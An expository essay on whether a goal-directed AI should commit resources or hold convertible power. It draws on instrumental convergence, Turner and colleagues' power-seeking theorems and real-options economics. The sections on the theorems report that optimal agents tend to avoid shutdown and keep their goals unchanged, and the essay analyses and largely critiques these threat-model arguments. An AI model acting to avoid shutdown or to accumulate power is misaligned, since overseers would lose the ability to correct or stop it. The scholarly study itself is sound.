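# When an AI should commit its resources and when it should keep them convertible: goal certainty, horizon and rivals

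## The choice between committing resources and keeping them convertible

An agent with a goal can turn its resources into something that serves the goal directly, or it can hold them as money, computing power or some other general means and choose a use later. The choice matters in the study of advanced AI because of a well-known argument that capable agents would gather resources and power whatever their goals were. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, describes power-seeking by artificial agents as a leading reason for concern about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The argument for gathering power is fairly simple, but when an agent should part with the power it already has is a separate and harder question.

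The standard example in this field is an AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) mentions it, along with AIs that count the grains of sand on Boracay or calculate decimals of pi forever, to illustrate how little an artificial mind need share with a human one. If the paperclip AI had a sum of money, it could build a clip factory today, or it could buy computers and keep the rest in cash. The factory would make clips from the first year but be good for almost nothing else. The computers and cash would make no clips, but the AI could later exchange them for a factory, a better factory, or something unrelated to clips.

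Making paperclips is this AI's *final goal*, which means the AI values it for its own sake. The factory, the computers and the cash are means to that goal. A *commitment*, such as building the factory, turns resources into a form that serves one goal or plan and that the AI cannot turn back without a large loss. A buyer with no interest in clips, for example, would pay only scrap prices for the bending machines. The cash and the computers are *convertible power*, meaning resources or positions that an agent can turn to many different goals. Such positions include a seat on a board or a standing right to use someone else's data centre, which can serve many of the same purposes as money. *Hedging* is keeping resources convertible so that the agent can serve whichever goal or plan turns out to be right. The *horizon*, T, is the length of time over which results count for the agent. If only the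 clips made in the next ten years matter to the AI, T is ten years.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI's resources yield 10 units of paperclips a year once committed, and that T is 10 years. Suppose also that the AI loses 10% of the value of its cash and computers when it converts them into what the goal needs. This share is the *conversion loss*, c. A factory the AI buys later with its convertible holdings then produces 9 units a year instead of 10.

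### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or tendencies that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". One of these is to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of the accompanying talk, Omohundro (2009) listed the resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and explained that AI systems would seek them because having more of them helps with almost all goals.

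In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes a chess robot with a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its search, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It therefore acquires a subgoal of getting more of both, although its utility function doesn't reward either directly. Omohundro adds that such a system will prefer to get resources sooner, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them.

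Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis. He called an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values, and listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that people feel. People with very different aims in life fill out tax returns, though nobody has a drive to do so. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a more recent restatement from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point that an AI doesn't need human-style greed to work to secure matter and energy.

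This seems to predict that an AI will accumulate resources. Bostrom observed that the value of resources depends on what one can do with them, and that with mature technology an agent could process basic resources to serve almost any goal. More resources would then be better for almost any goal, and it is hard to find a level at which more stops helping. Bostrom considered an AI that has to make just 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI has a reason to continue as long as it has nothing better to do and gives up nothing relevant by acquiring resources. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the condition more exactly. A goal implies the use of every available joule if, for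 every plan, there is a slightly better plan that uses one more joule. Plans for making paperclips plausibly meet that condition, as do plans for making diamonds or for keeping a single button pressed as long as possible.

The thesis compares having more resources with having fewer, so it doesn't support the idea that a capable agent will accumulate money and computing power and leave them unspent. In Arbital's example, a player at the start of a very complicated game must choose between gathering more resources later and never gathering any more. Most people would guess that the player chooses the first, even without knowing the player's goal. The paperclip AI considering its factory plans has a different choice, between committing the resources it has to factories and keeping them convertible. Knowing that more resources would be better doesn't help it make that choice.

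Arbital also warns that showing a strategy helps with most goals, compared with doing nothing, does not show that agents will converge on it. A $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco gets the traveller there, but so does a $400 one. To establish that agents with many different goals would keep their power convertible, one would have to show that no policy of committing it does better for most of those goals. Omohundro's chess robot example and Bostrom's thesis were not meant to show this.

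### Power has to go somewhere

Unspent cash makes no paperclips, so if the paperclip AI keeps all its resources convertible for all ten years, it finishes with zero units, the same as an AI that started with nothing. Its goal gives it a reason to seek convertible power, but that power is valuable to it only if used, and using it eventually means giving some of it up.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) give Omohundro's thesis a mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They argue that resources are never detrimental, since they can only expand what the agent is free to do. Resources have positive value when the agent's best available strategy includes an action it could not take without them. In their model, the agent's score depends only on the final state of the world and doesn't count its pool of resources, so any resources left in the pool at the end are worth nothing.

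Arbital argues that if designers gave a paperclip AI a separate liking for resources, on the theory that every successful agent needs one, it would make fewer clips, because it might be "tempted to hold onto resources instead of making paperclips with them". An AI that valued resources only as a convergent means would treat them the way a strong chess program treats its pawns. The program picks the move most likely to end in checkmate. Because those moves usually seem to protect its pawns, an onlooker might conclude that it has a rule about them, but it has none and will sacrifice a pawn when that is the best move.

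None of this contradicts the original thesis. Bostrom wrote that we can predict agents will see the convergent values "pursued and used" for their final goals, and "used" matters as much as "pursued". Omohundro's chess robot has a drive toward efficiency as well as a drive to acquire. It aims to make every joule, atom and bit of storage count toward expected utility. Money left idle in a bank does badly by that standard unless waiting itself benefits the agent.

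Omohundro also proposes a "resource balance principle", under which an agent should spread its resources over its subsystems so that a little extra would add equally to expected utility in each. He applies it to things like processes, hardware and storage. In the clip case, it would mean moving money from cash into the factory as long as the next dollar would do more good there. This is surely right, but it assumes we already know what a dollar is worth as cash to an agent that cares only about clips, and working that out is most of the difficulty.

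Accumulating and spending can also be successive phases of one plan. Among the strategies that Arbital counts as arguably convergent is an "exploration" phase, in which the agent looks for the best designs, ahead of an "exploitation" phase in which it uses them. Bostrom has a biological case in a footnote, where he is discussing agents for whom knowledge and intelligence cost more than they bring in. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for good, and then digests part of its own brain, since an animal cemented to a rock has less to work out. The swimming and the brain are general abilities, and the larva keeps them for exactly as long as it has a choice left to make. (Bostrom adds that one can see something similar in academics who get tenure.)

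### Spending on the goal and building the means to it

The paperclip AI can give up convertible power by buying steel wire and electricity and turning them into clips, or by building the factory. These acts leave the agent in quite different positions, though neither is reversible in any useful sense.

When the AI spends resources directly on clips, it gets the clips immediately. If its goal counts clips made, rather than clips still in existence at the end, no later event can undo that result. Building a factory converts general means into specialized ones, which have made no clips on the day the factory opens and whose whole value lies in future output. In the numerical case, the factory would deliver 100 units over ten years, but if it burns down after the third year, the AI has 30 units and a ruined factory. Unlike direct spending, building specialized means is a bet that the plan will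 stay a good one until they have produced enough to justify building them.

Even an agent that wants unlimited matter and energy can have reason to leave its past commitments in place. Arbital notes that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't necessarily tear apart a working factory to "acquire more resources", at least until the factory had made all the clips it was going to help make.

Some building projects are hard to undo but commit the agent to very little. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take a good deal of energy to produce and later make up for it by collecting energy. Nobody can turn a panel back into the money it cost, but the electricity it produces is as useful to a chess robot as to a paperclip maximizer. Bostrom's self-replicating space probes are a larger example, since a one-off investment brings a growing supply of resources that aren't tied to any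 particular use. A commitment therefore involves both a loss if the agent reverses it and resources in a form that serves one goal or plan. The second condition comes in degrees. A mill that draws steel wire could supply makers of fences and springs as well as makers of clips, so it falls between the bank balance and the bending machine.

### Hedging and diversification

In everyday speech, "hedging your bets" covers two practices that need to be kept separate here. Suppose the paperclip AI does not yet know whether steel clips, plastic clips or both count. It could put half of its stock into a steel-clip factory and half into a plastic-clip factory. This is *diversification*, because the AI has committed everything, but to different uses. Or it could hold cash and computers until it finds out, and then build the right factory. This is hedging in the sense defined above.

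If only one material counts, the diversified AI makes 5 units of the right clips and 5 units of worthless ones every year. The hedging AI makes nothing until it learns which material counts, then makes 9 units a year. An AI that guesses and puts its whole stock into steel makes 10 units of the right clips a year if steel counts and none if it doesn't.

Diversification protects the agent from being wholly wrong, even if it never learns the answer. If the answer does come, the agent can make little use of it, because the money is already in two factories. Hedging helps only if the agent learns something and acts on it, so an agent that will learn nothing more has no reason to hedge, though it may well have reason to diversify. An agent can also build a small steel-clip factory now and keep the rest of its money in cash, in which case only the cash counts as hedging.

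### The conditions that decide the choice

Bostrom qualified his thesis in ways that suggest what the choice depends on. Agents that lack the technology to acquire resources easily, or to convert generic resources into useful infrastructure, may often find it not worthwhile to build up their holdings. The same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power, though he thought the strategic considerations in that case were not yet fully understood. An agent that heavily discounts the future may also decline to develop a capability it could only use much later.

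For the paperclip AI the open conditions are these:

- how well it can predict the world, including steel prices, next year's machines and whether the factory will work at all;
- whether it is certain of its own goal, or might discover that it was wrong about what to make;
- how long its horizon is, and whether the uncommitted stock grows in the meantime;
- whether it has rivals, who might take its holdings or get to the best opportunities before it does;
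- how large the conversion loss is, which for actual money and actual computers is a question of fact.

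## A fixed, known goal in a predictable world

In the simplest case, the paperclip AI knows that it wants clips, knows what each plan would produce, and has no rivals. Idle resources don't grow, and a clip made in the first year counts for as much as one made in the tenth.

If the AI puts its whole stock into a factory on the first day, it makes 10 units a year for 10 years, or 100 in total. If it instead turns the stock into computers and cash, leaves them idle for a year, and then exchanges them for a factory, the factory is a tenth smaller and has only nine years to run. It then makes 9 units a year, or 81 in total. Of the 19 units lost, 9 are due to the conversion loss and 10 to the idle year, and those 10 would be lost even if conversion lost nothing.

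Each further year of waiting reduces the total by another 9 units, so the total is 72 if the AI builds after two years and 45 if it builds after five. Dividing the stock doesn't help either. If the AI puts half into a factory at once and the other half a year later, the total is 50 + 40.5 = 90.5. This is more than it would get by holding everything for that year, but only because it delayed less of the stock.

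Giving up those 19 units left the AI free, for a year, to go into springs or fences instead. That freedom adds no value here, because an agent with a known goal values a set of options exactly as much as the best option in it. After a year, the best use of the computers and cash is a factory that makes 81 units of clips. A fence business would make no clips, so being able to start one doesn't raise that figure.

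Option value is the difference between the value an agent expects if it learns first and then picks the best plan, and the value it expects if it picks the plan that looks best now. In symbols, it is E[max V] − max E[V], where V is the value of a plan to the agent and E is the average over the things it might learn. When each plan has a single known value, the two terms are equal and option value is zero, so an AI that waits to choose ends up with a choice it could have made on the first day.

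This argument allows some kinds of waiting. If the AI knew that next year's factories would make twice as much from the same stock, waiting would give it 0.9 × 20 × 9 = 162 units, and it should wait. That is a form of growth, which the base case excludes. The AI may also have to raise cash first because sellers won't accept anything else for a factory. It then holds convertible power for a while, but as a step in a plan it has already chosen.

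### Measuring power over many goals

This may seem to conflict with the best-known theorems about power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in certain environments, it is optimal for an agent with most goals to keep its options open.

The setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward). An MDP has a finite set of states, such as the possible screens of the video game Pac-Man, and a set of actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, not on how the agent got there. A *reward function* assigns each state a number and represents the agent's goal. The *discount factor*, γ, lies between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much as the same reward now. A policy is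 a rule that picks an action in every state. The *optimal policy* achieves the highest expected total of discounted reward from each state, and that total is the state's optimal value for that reward function.

Turner and colleagues then define the POWER of a state, in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word, as the value an optimal agent could get from it, averaged over many possible goals:

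POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, V(s, γ) is the optimal value of s for that R, and E is the average over the draws. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't control that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a reward per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

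Let the reward of each state be an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in a state with reward r gets r at every step, so its POWER is the average value of r, which is 1/2. An agent that can move at once to either of two states and stay there will take the better one, and the better of two such rewards averages 2/3. With three states the average is 3/4, and with n it is n/(n + 1). Each additional choice increases POWER, but by less than the one before.

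POWER depends heavily on which goals are included in the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal in the distribution is to be in a dead-end state, the dead end has maximal POWER. Similarly, if clips are the only goal in a version of the running example with no end date, a factory that makes 10 units a year has a POWER of 10, while cash that the AI can exchange for a 9-unit factory has a POWER of 9. When the goal is known, POWER is just the amount of the goal that the agent can get, so committing to the factory scores higher than holding the cash.

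### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues compare two states by the futures open from each. Every policy an agent could follow produces a record of how often it visits each state, with later visits counting for less. The set of these records represents the agent's options. One set contains a *copy* of another if swapping the names of some pairs of states in the second set makes every option in it match one in the first.

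In a small example map, an agent starts by going left or right and can't come back. The left has two places, one where the agent can stay and one it can visit but must leave. The right also has two places, and the agent can stay in either. The right therefore contains a copy of the left, plus the option to stay in the second place. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of each left-hand place and its right-hand counterpart produces a reward function that makes going right better. So every goal that favours left has a partner that favours right, but some goals that favour right have no partner that favours left.

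"Most goals" has an exact meaning here. Start from any reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. A claim holds for most goals if at least as many of the shuffled versions support it as support its reverse, whichever reward function one started from. (The definition also covers distributions over reward functions, which one can shuffle in the same way.)

The theorem on keeping options open compares two actions in the same state, and it requires that the futures after the first action contain a copy of the futures after the second. It has two conclusions, each with a further condition:

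- If the agent can't get back to the starting state after the second action, the first action leads to at least as much POWER for most goals.
- If the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them at the start, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second, again for most goals.

Both hold for every γ. By this reasoning, for most goals, a robot crossing a room would not immediately break a vase, because breaking it removes options and adds none. But Turner and colleagues admit that the required symmetries are hard to satisfy. Their second theorem, for agents that care only about average reward over unlimited time, applies more widely. It requires a copy only among the states or cycles where the agent could finally settle, provided these share no states with the remaining ones. Shutdown is one such state among many, so these agents tend to avoid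 it. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possible endings.

### An observer's ignorance of the goal

A variant of the paperclip choice shows which goals the count includes. Suppose the agent can either build a clip factory at once or hold cash. If it holds cash, it can later build the clip factory or a wire mill, or keep the cash forever. If the rewards of these three outcomes are independent random draws and γ is close to 1, holding cash is the right first move for two thirds of the possible goals.

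Holding cash is optimal for two thirds of the goals, which are those for which the wire mill is best and those for which cash is best, as for an agent that likes having money for its own sake. For the remaining third, the clip factory is best, and building it immediately is always optimal, whatever γ is. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goal should therefore bet two to one that it will hold cash. But the agent knows that it wants clips, so it builds the factory immediately.

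Turner makes the same distinction in a plain-language account of the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. POWER averages a state's value over possible reward functions, from behind a "veil of ignorance" about which one applies. The theorems describe a pattern across different goals and don't establish when anyone should seek power for their own goals. The average would describe an agent's own position only if the agent didn't yet know what it would want.

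Turner and colleagues write that their results don't depend on uncertainty, because they also apply when the reward function is known. This is true, but the theorems then concern how many shuffled versions of that reward function favour keeping options open. The original may well be among the minority that don't, as the clip goal is in this example.

The theorems describe optimal agents, which in Turner's account usually end up using their POWER, as consumers do their money, rather than holding on to it indefinitely. An agent that always chose the move with the most POWER would in some environments stay where it was, which a farsighted agent would rarely have reason to do. Whether a generally useful position is worth visiting also depends on where the agent starts. Turner's example is someone who has to travel quickly to a random point on Earth. They will probably begin by driving to the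 nearest airport, since few points are within driving distance. But if they have a private jet that can fly anywhere from where it stands, they don't need the airport.

### Trade school and college

That dependence on the starting point complicated an early reading of the theorems. Suppose someone can go to college and then into either of two careers, or go to trade school, which leads to a third. Trade school graduates can still go to college, so trade school keeps all three careers open, while college keeps only two.

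In an appendix, Turner and colleagues analyze an environment of this kind, with γ at 1 and rewards drawn independently between 0 and 1. The trade school state has a POWER of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for college. Yet going to trade school first is optimal for only one third of goals. Each of the three careers is equally likely to be the best, and two of them require college. Someone whose best career is one of those two has no reason to go to trade school first.

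The figures can disagree because POWER is an average over goals, so a large gain for a few goals can raise it. Trade school's whole advantage, 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12, comes from the one-third of goals that rank the trade first. Those goals gain 1/4 on average from having the trade available, and the others gain nothing.

Turner first presented the theorems as support for the claim that an agent seeks out whichever future states offer the most resources or power. Turner softened the claim after Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, pointed out the problem. The example rules out any general theorem of that form, because a state can have high POWER and still be too far out of the way. The theorems still support a more limited claim, that from a given starting point, and in suitable environments, agents tend to choose the states that give them more control.

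Turner and colleagues contrast such detours with a fork, where two actions lead to entirely separate sets of final states. The side with more final states tends to have more POWER and to be optimal, at least for agents that care about long-run averages. They think forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. But choosing whether to build a clip factory now or later isn't a fork, because both options lead to the factory and one just takes longer.

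A conversion loss makes it worse to hold convertible resources before committing them. Suppose an agent can build a clip factory, a spring factory or a fence factory on the first day, or hold cash that will buy any of them later at a 10% loss. Let the reward for each product be an independent draw between 0 and 1, and let cash bring no reward. Each factory has a POWER of 1/2, and the cash has 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.675. Cash has the most POWER, but it is optimal for none of the goals, because the agent could build the factory it wants on the first day and avoid the loss.

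### Predicting an agent with a random goal

Two philosophers have since asked what an observer could predict about an agent with an unknown goal, without assuming an MDP. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. The draw favours no outcome, and how much Sia likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes any other. Given any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one.

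Gallow finds three biases that can appear when Sia has three or more options or makes several choices in a row. Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, because the expected value of a gamble over many outcomes averages the random values Sia places on them, so it usually lies near the middle and is seldom the highest. In many decisions, Sia also tends to keep its present desires, since an agent with altered desires would make choices that the present Sia may not like. The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better technology, greater intelligence or more resources.

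The third bias comes closest to the idea of convertible power, and Gallow illustrates it with a game. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. With ten prizes, the first has only a one in ten chance of being Sia's favourite, so an observer should expect Sia to wait. But Sia knows which prize it wants and takes it on the day it comes, whether that is the first day or the third. It waits only because that prize hasn't arrived yet, not to keep its options open.

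A preference for having more choices also differs from a preference for staying alive. Gallow supposes that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Most plans begin with roulette, because only roulette leads to further choices. If all else is equal, a Sia that picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it is therefore much more likely to play roulette than to take the safe option.

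How much these results weaken the idea of instrumental convergence depends partly on whether one compares complete plans or first steps. Any two complete plans have even odds of beating each other, just as any two acts do, but most of the best plans may still share a first step. In the prize game, "take the first prize" is as likely to beat "wait and take the second" as to lose to it, yet nine out of ten agents begin by waiting. Similarly, almost all the best plans for a long project might begin by gathering resources, even if no single plan of that kind were more likely than not to beat any single plan of another kind. The assumption that an agent's likings for different outcomes are independent is also doubtful, because an agent that wants clips will value a world with a million clips about as highly as a world with a million and one.

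Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis and states it more generally. His agents move through a decision tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. At each position, an agent can bring about certain probability distributions over the outcomes, called lotteries, and it has more power when it can choose from a wider set of them. A "random agent" maximizes expected utility, using a utility function drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules nothing out and gives zero probability to indifference among all outcomes.

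If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the first (Proposition 1). It may still choose the second, because the extra lotteries may be no use to it and Tarsney assumes that agents break ties at random. If the first set of lotteries is wider in every direction, so that the agent can do a little better whatever it wants, a random agent chooses the wider set with probability 1 (Proposition 2). Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or computing power may widen the set in this way, although it takes a good deal of idealization to suppose that they help with every end.

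The next two propositions allow outcomes to be relabelled, much as Turner and colleagues do with states. If a relabelled copy of one set fits inside another, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one (Proposition 3). If the copy fits inside without touching the larger set's edge, the agent is more likely to choose the larger set, though not certain to (Proposition 4).

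In Proposition 5, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents, because which position they choose can depend on what sort of goals they are likely to have. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and then gets one of the other nine at random. In the other, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should choose the first position and rule out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that is happy with only one outcome should choose the second and raise that outcome's chance, which gives it 3/12 rather than 1/9.

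The positive results mostly don't cover the paperclip AI's choice between holding cash and committing it to a factory. Proposition 2 is a good guide to choices between more and less of the same resource. For example, if someone offers the AI 10% more stock for nothing, it will accept, because it can then make 110 units of clips instead of 100. But from the factory the AI can reach 100 units of clips and no fences, while from cash it can reach 81 units of clips or some fences, so neither set of outcomes contains the other.

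Proposition 3 ranks holding above committing, but only by swapping "100 units of clips" with "81 units of clips". To an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal, a preference for 81 is as likely as a preference for 100. An observer who knows that the agent wants clips can rule out a preference for 81, so the ranking no longer predicts what the agent will do.

### When power is useful but not worth pursuing

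Gallow objects that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power is the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so is a free birthday candle, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his elementary results still have content. If a position gives an agent more possibilities in every respect, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. The results also roughly cover survival, since an agent that stays alive can usually bring about what would have happened without it by doing nothing. But Tarsney concedes that real options will rarely if ever meet the conditions of Propositions 1 and 2, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

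Even when power would be useful, it may not be worth pursuing. Gallow observes that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values his time more and would probably fail. He also describes an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to develop advanced technology on the way would only delay the milk.

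Suppose the paperclip AI in the running example could spend its first two years gathering resources and then build a larger factory, with no conversion loss. If its stock grew by 10%, it would make 11 × 8 = 88 units, fewer than the 100 it would make by building at once. If its stock grew by half, it would make 15 × 8 = 120. The extra resources are useful to it in both cases, but it has reason to pursue them only in the second, because its stock must grow by more than 25% to make up for the two years of lost production.

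Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the instrumental convergence thesis into two claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. In his original statement of the thesis, Bostrom infers the second claim from the first. Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others to one of them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

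The argument that AI could bring about an existential catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, that agents are likely to seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad calls this claim *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* and argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't establish it. The theorems bear most directly on avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues themselves call the step from there to accumulating resources at others' expense a conjecture.

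Thorstad also attacks the method of counting goals with a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where an agent counts sheep and can never leave. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the theorems imply that going there is optimal for most goals. A defender could accept this, but then there would be an easy way to make AI safe. Or the defender could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same and wouldn't value Dreamland more for its size. The second reply is surely better, but it also weakens the original argument, which relied on shutdown being one state among very many.

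His other objection is that an agent maximizes its own values, and shuffled versions of those values don't affect what it does. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber's values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have ended up with them. An AI that learns its values from reasonably good training isn't drawing them at random either. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this, noting that giving every shuffled version equal weight is an assumption and that some versions may be more likely in practice.

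In a May 2023 note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner calls the account correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. He points readers to follow-up work that drops the assumption of optimal policies and treats reward more realistically.

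Defenders of the wider argument can still point out that people may know very little about an AI's goals. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good reward functions, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't reward harmful power-seeking. The wider argument also assumes that, if agents tend to seek power by default, it is hard to be very confident before deploying a new one that training has removed this tendency. Tarsney states this premise without defending it, and thinks it unclear whether reliably removing such tendencies will be hard. But he considers even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power more than enough to worry about. He thinks it would be more useful to know the chance that such an agent would seek power when it may well fail and would lose a lot by failing. Calculating that would require a well-founded estimate of which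 goals AI systems are likely to end up with and what they would sacrifice by seeking power.

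## A known goal in an uncertain world

The paperclip AI may be certain that it wants clips but not know which factory will make the most. Suppose it can build an established type of factory, which makes 10 units a year, or one with a new kind of bending machine, which is equally likely to make 20 units a year or none. Another company is testing the new machine, and the result will be public in a year.

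If the AI builds today, it expects 100 units over ten years from either factory, since the new machine makes either 200 or nothing. If it holds cash until the result is out, it has nine years left and loses 10% on conversion. It then makes 0.9 × 20 × 9 = 162 units if the machine works, and 0.9 × 10 × 9 = 81 from an established factory if it doesn't. The average is 121.5 units, so waiting gains 21.5 even though the AI is certain of its goal.

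Knowing the result today would be better still. The AI would then expect 150 units, so the option value is 150 − 100 = 50 units. The idle year and the conversion loss reduce that by 28.5 units.

Waiting helps only because the test result can change what the AI builds. If the new machine were the only way to make clips, waiting would give 162 units or none, an average of 81, and the AI should build today. If the machine failed the test, the AI would still have its cash but no way to turn it into clips. In the lecture notes *Finance Theory II*, Jenter (2003) has students look for options in a business plan in much the same way, by asking what the managers will learn and which decisions that information would change.

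The best choice also depends on p, the probability the AI assigns to the new machine working. Building the new machine today gives 200p units on average, building the established factory gives 100, and waiting gives 81 + 81p. Waiting is best when p is between about 23% and 68%. Below that range the AI should build the established factory at once, and above it the new machine, though either choice may turn out to be wrong.

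### The bad news principle

Economists have mostly studied this choice as a problem for firms. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

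If the firm builds today, its expected income is worth $1,100 in today's money, for a net gain of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected gain is $386, so waiting is better. The rule taught in business schools, to invest whenever expected income is worth more than the cost, favors building today because it ignores the option to wait. Building today uses up that option, which is worth $386 and brings the full cost to $1,186, more than the factory is worth.

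The advantage of waiting does not depend on disliking risk. The firm could protect itself completely against a fall in the price by selling widget futures, which are contracts that fix a price in advance, and building today would still be worth $300 and waiting $386.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a general rule. An investor should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance of learning next period that the commitment was a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In the widget case, a year's delay loses $100 of revenue but saves $73 of interest on the $800, so it costs $27. There is an even chance that the price will fall and the $800 factory will be worth only $550. That $250 loss is $227 in today's money, so the expected loss is $114. Allowing for rounding, the firm gains $86 by waiting, which is the difference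 between $114 and $27.

The high price of $150 doesn't affect whether the firm should build today or wait, provided it would build at the high price and not at the low one. If L is the low price, building today is worth 5L − 336 dollars more than waiting, so the low price would have to be above about $67 to justify building today. Raising the high price to $1,500 would make the project far more valuable without changing the decision.

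This is the *bad news principle*. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, credits it to the 1983 version of Bernanke's paper and explains why the good news cancels out. If the price rises, a firm that built early and one that waited will both own a factory and earn the same from then on. The only difference is that the early firm earns whatever the project brings in before the good news arrives, while the one that waited pays for its factory later, or never.

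Bernanke showed that a change can raise a project's average payoff and still strengthen the case for waiting. Suppose the two possible widget prices are $300 and $20 instead of $150 and $50. The value of building today rises from $300 to $900, but the value of waiting rises to $1,136, so the gain from waiting grows from $86 to $236.

Maoz extended the principle to a model in which profits can rise or fall in every period, and found that the profit level at which a firm enters does not depend on what happens above that level. If a government capped very high profits, for example, the project would be worth less, but the firm would still invest at the same point. Some evidence suggests that people follow the principle too. *Investment under Uncertainty: Testing the Options Model with Professional Traders* reports an experiment in which the choices of students and traders broadly fitted the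 theory.

The principle does not hold exactly for the paperclip AI. The size of the good news matters to an agent with a fixed end date and a conversion loss, because waiting reduces what it gets if the news is good. If the new machine works, an AI that waited makes 162 units instead of 200, and that loss grows with the machine's output. If a working machine made 43 units a year instead of 20, the AI should build it today despite the even chance of getting nothing. The widget firm loses only its first year of revenue, which is the same in both cases, and its factory lasts forever.

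### How good a project has to be

In the widget example, all the uncertainty disappears after a year. Usually new information keeps arriving, and an agent that always waited for more would never build anything. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) works out when the agent should stop waiting, and *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) makes that model part of a general theory of irreversible investment.

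In the model, an agent can at any time pay a fixed cost I, which it can't recover, for a project whose present value is V. The agent always knows today's V but not how it will move:

dV = αV dt + σV dz

Here α is the expected growth rate of V, dt is a short interval of time, and dz is a random shock. The *volatility*, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V. The opportunity never expires, and a 10% rise is as likely when V is large as when it is small. The best rule is therefore to invest the first time V reaches a fixed level, V*.

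Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, explain the choice of V* as a trade-off between a larger gain and a later one. An agent that holds out for V* gains V* − I when it invests, but it has to wait for V to climb that far. On average the wait multiplies the value of the gain by (V/V*)^β, where β is a number greater than 1. If the agent sets its target 1% higher, this factor falls by about β percent. The target that maximizes (V* − I) × (V/V*)^β satisfies

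V*/I = β/(β − 1)

and β is the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

β depends on the interest rate, r, and the payout rate, δ, as well as the volatility. The payout rate is the share of the project's value that its owner receives each year, which an agent misses while it waits. In Pindyck's example of an apartment building, the payout is the rent. For an agent that cares only about expected value, α equals r − δ.

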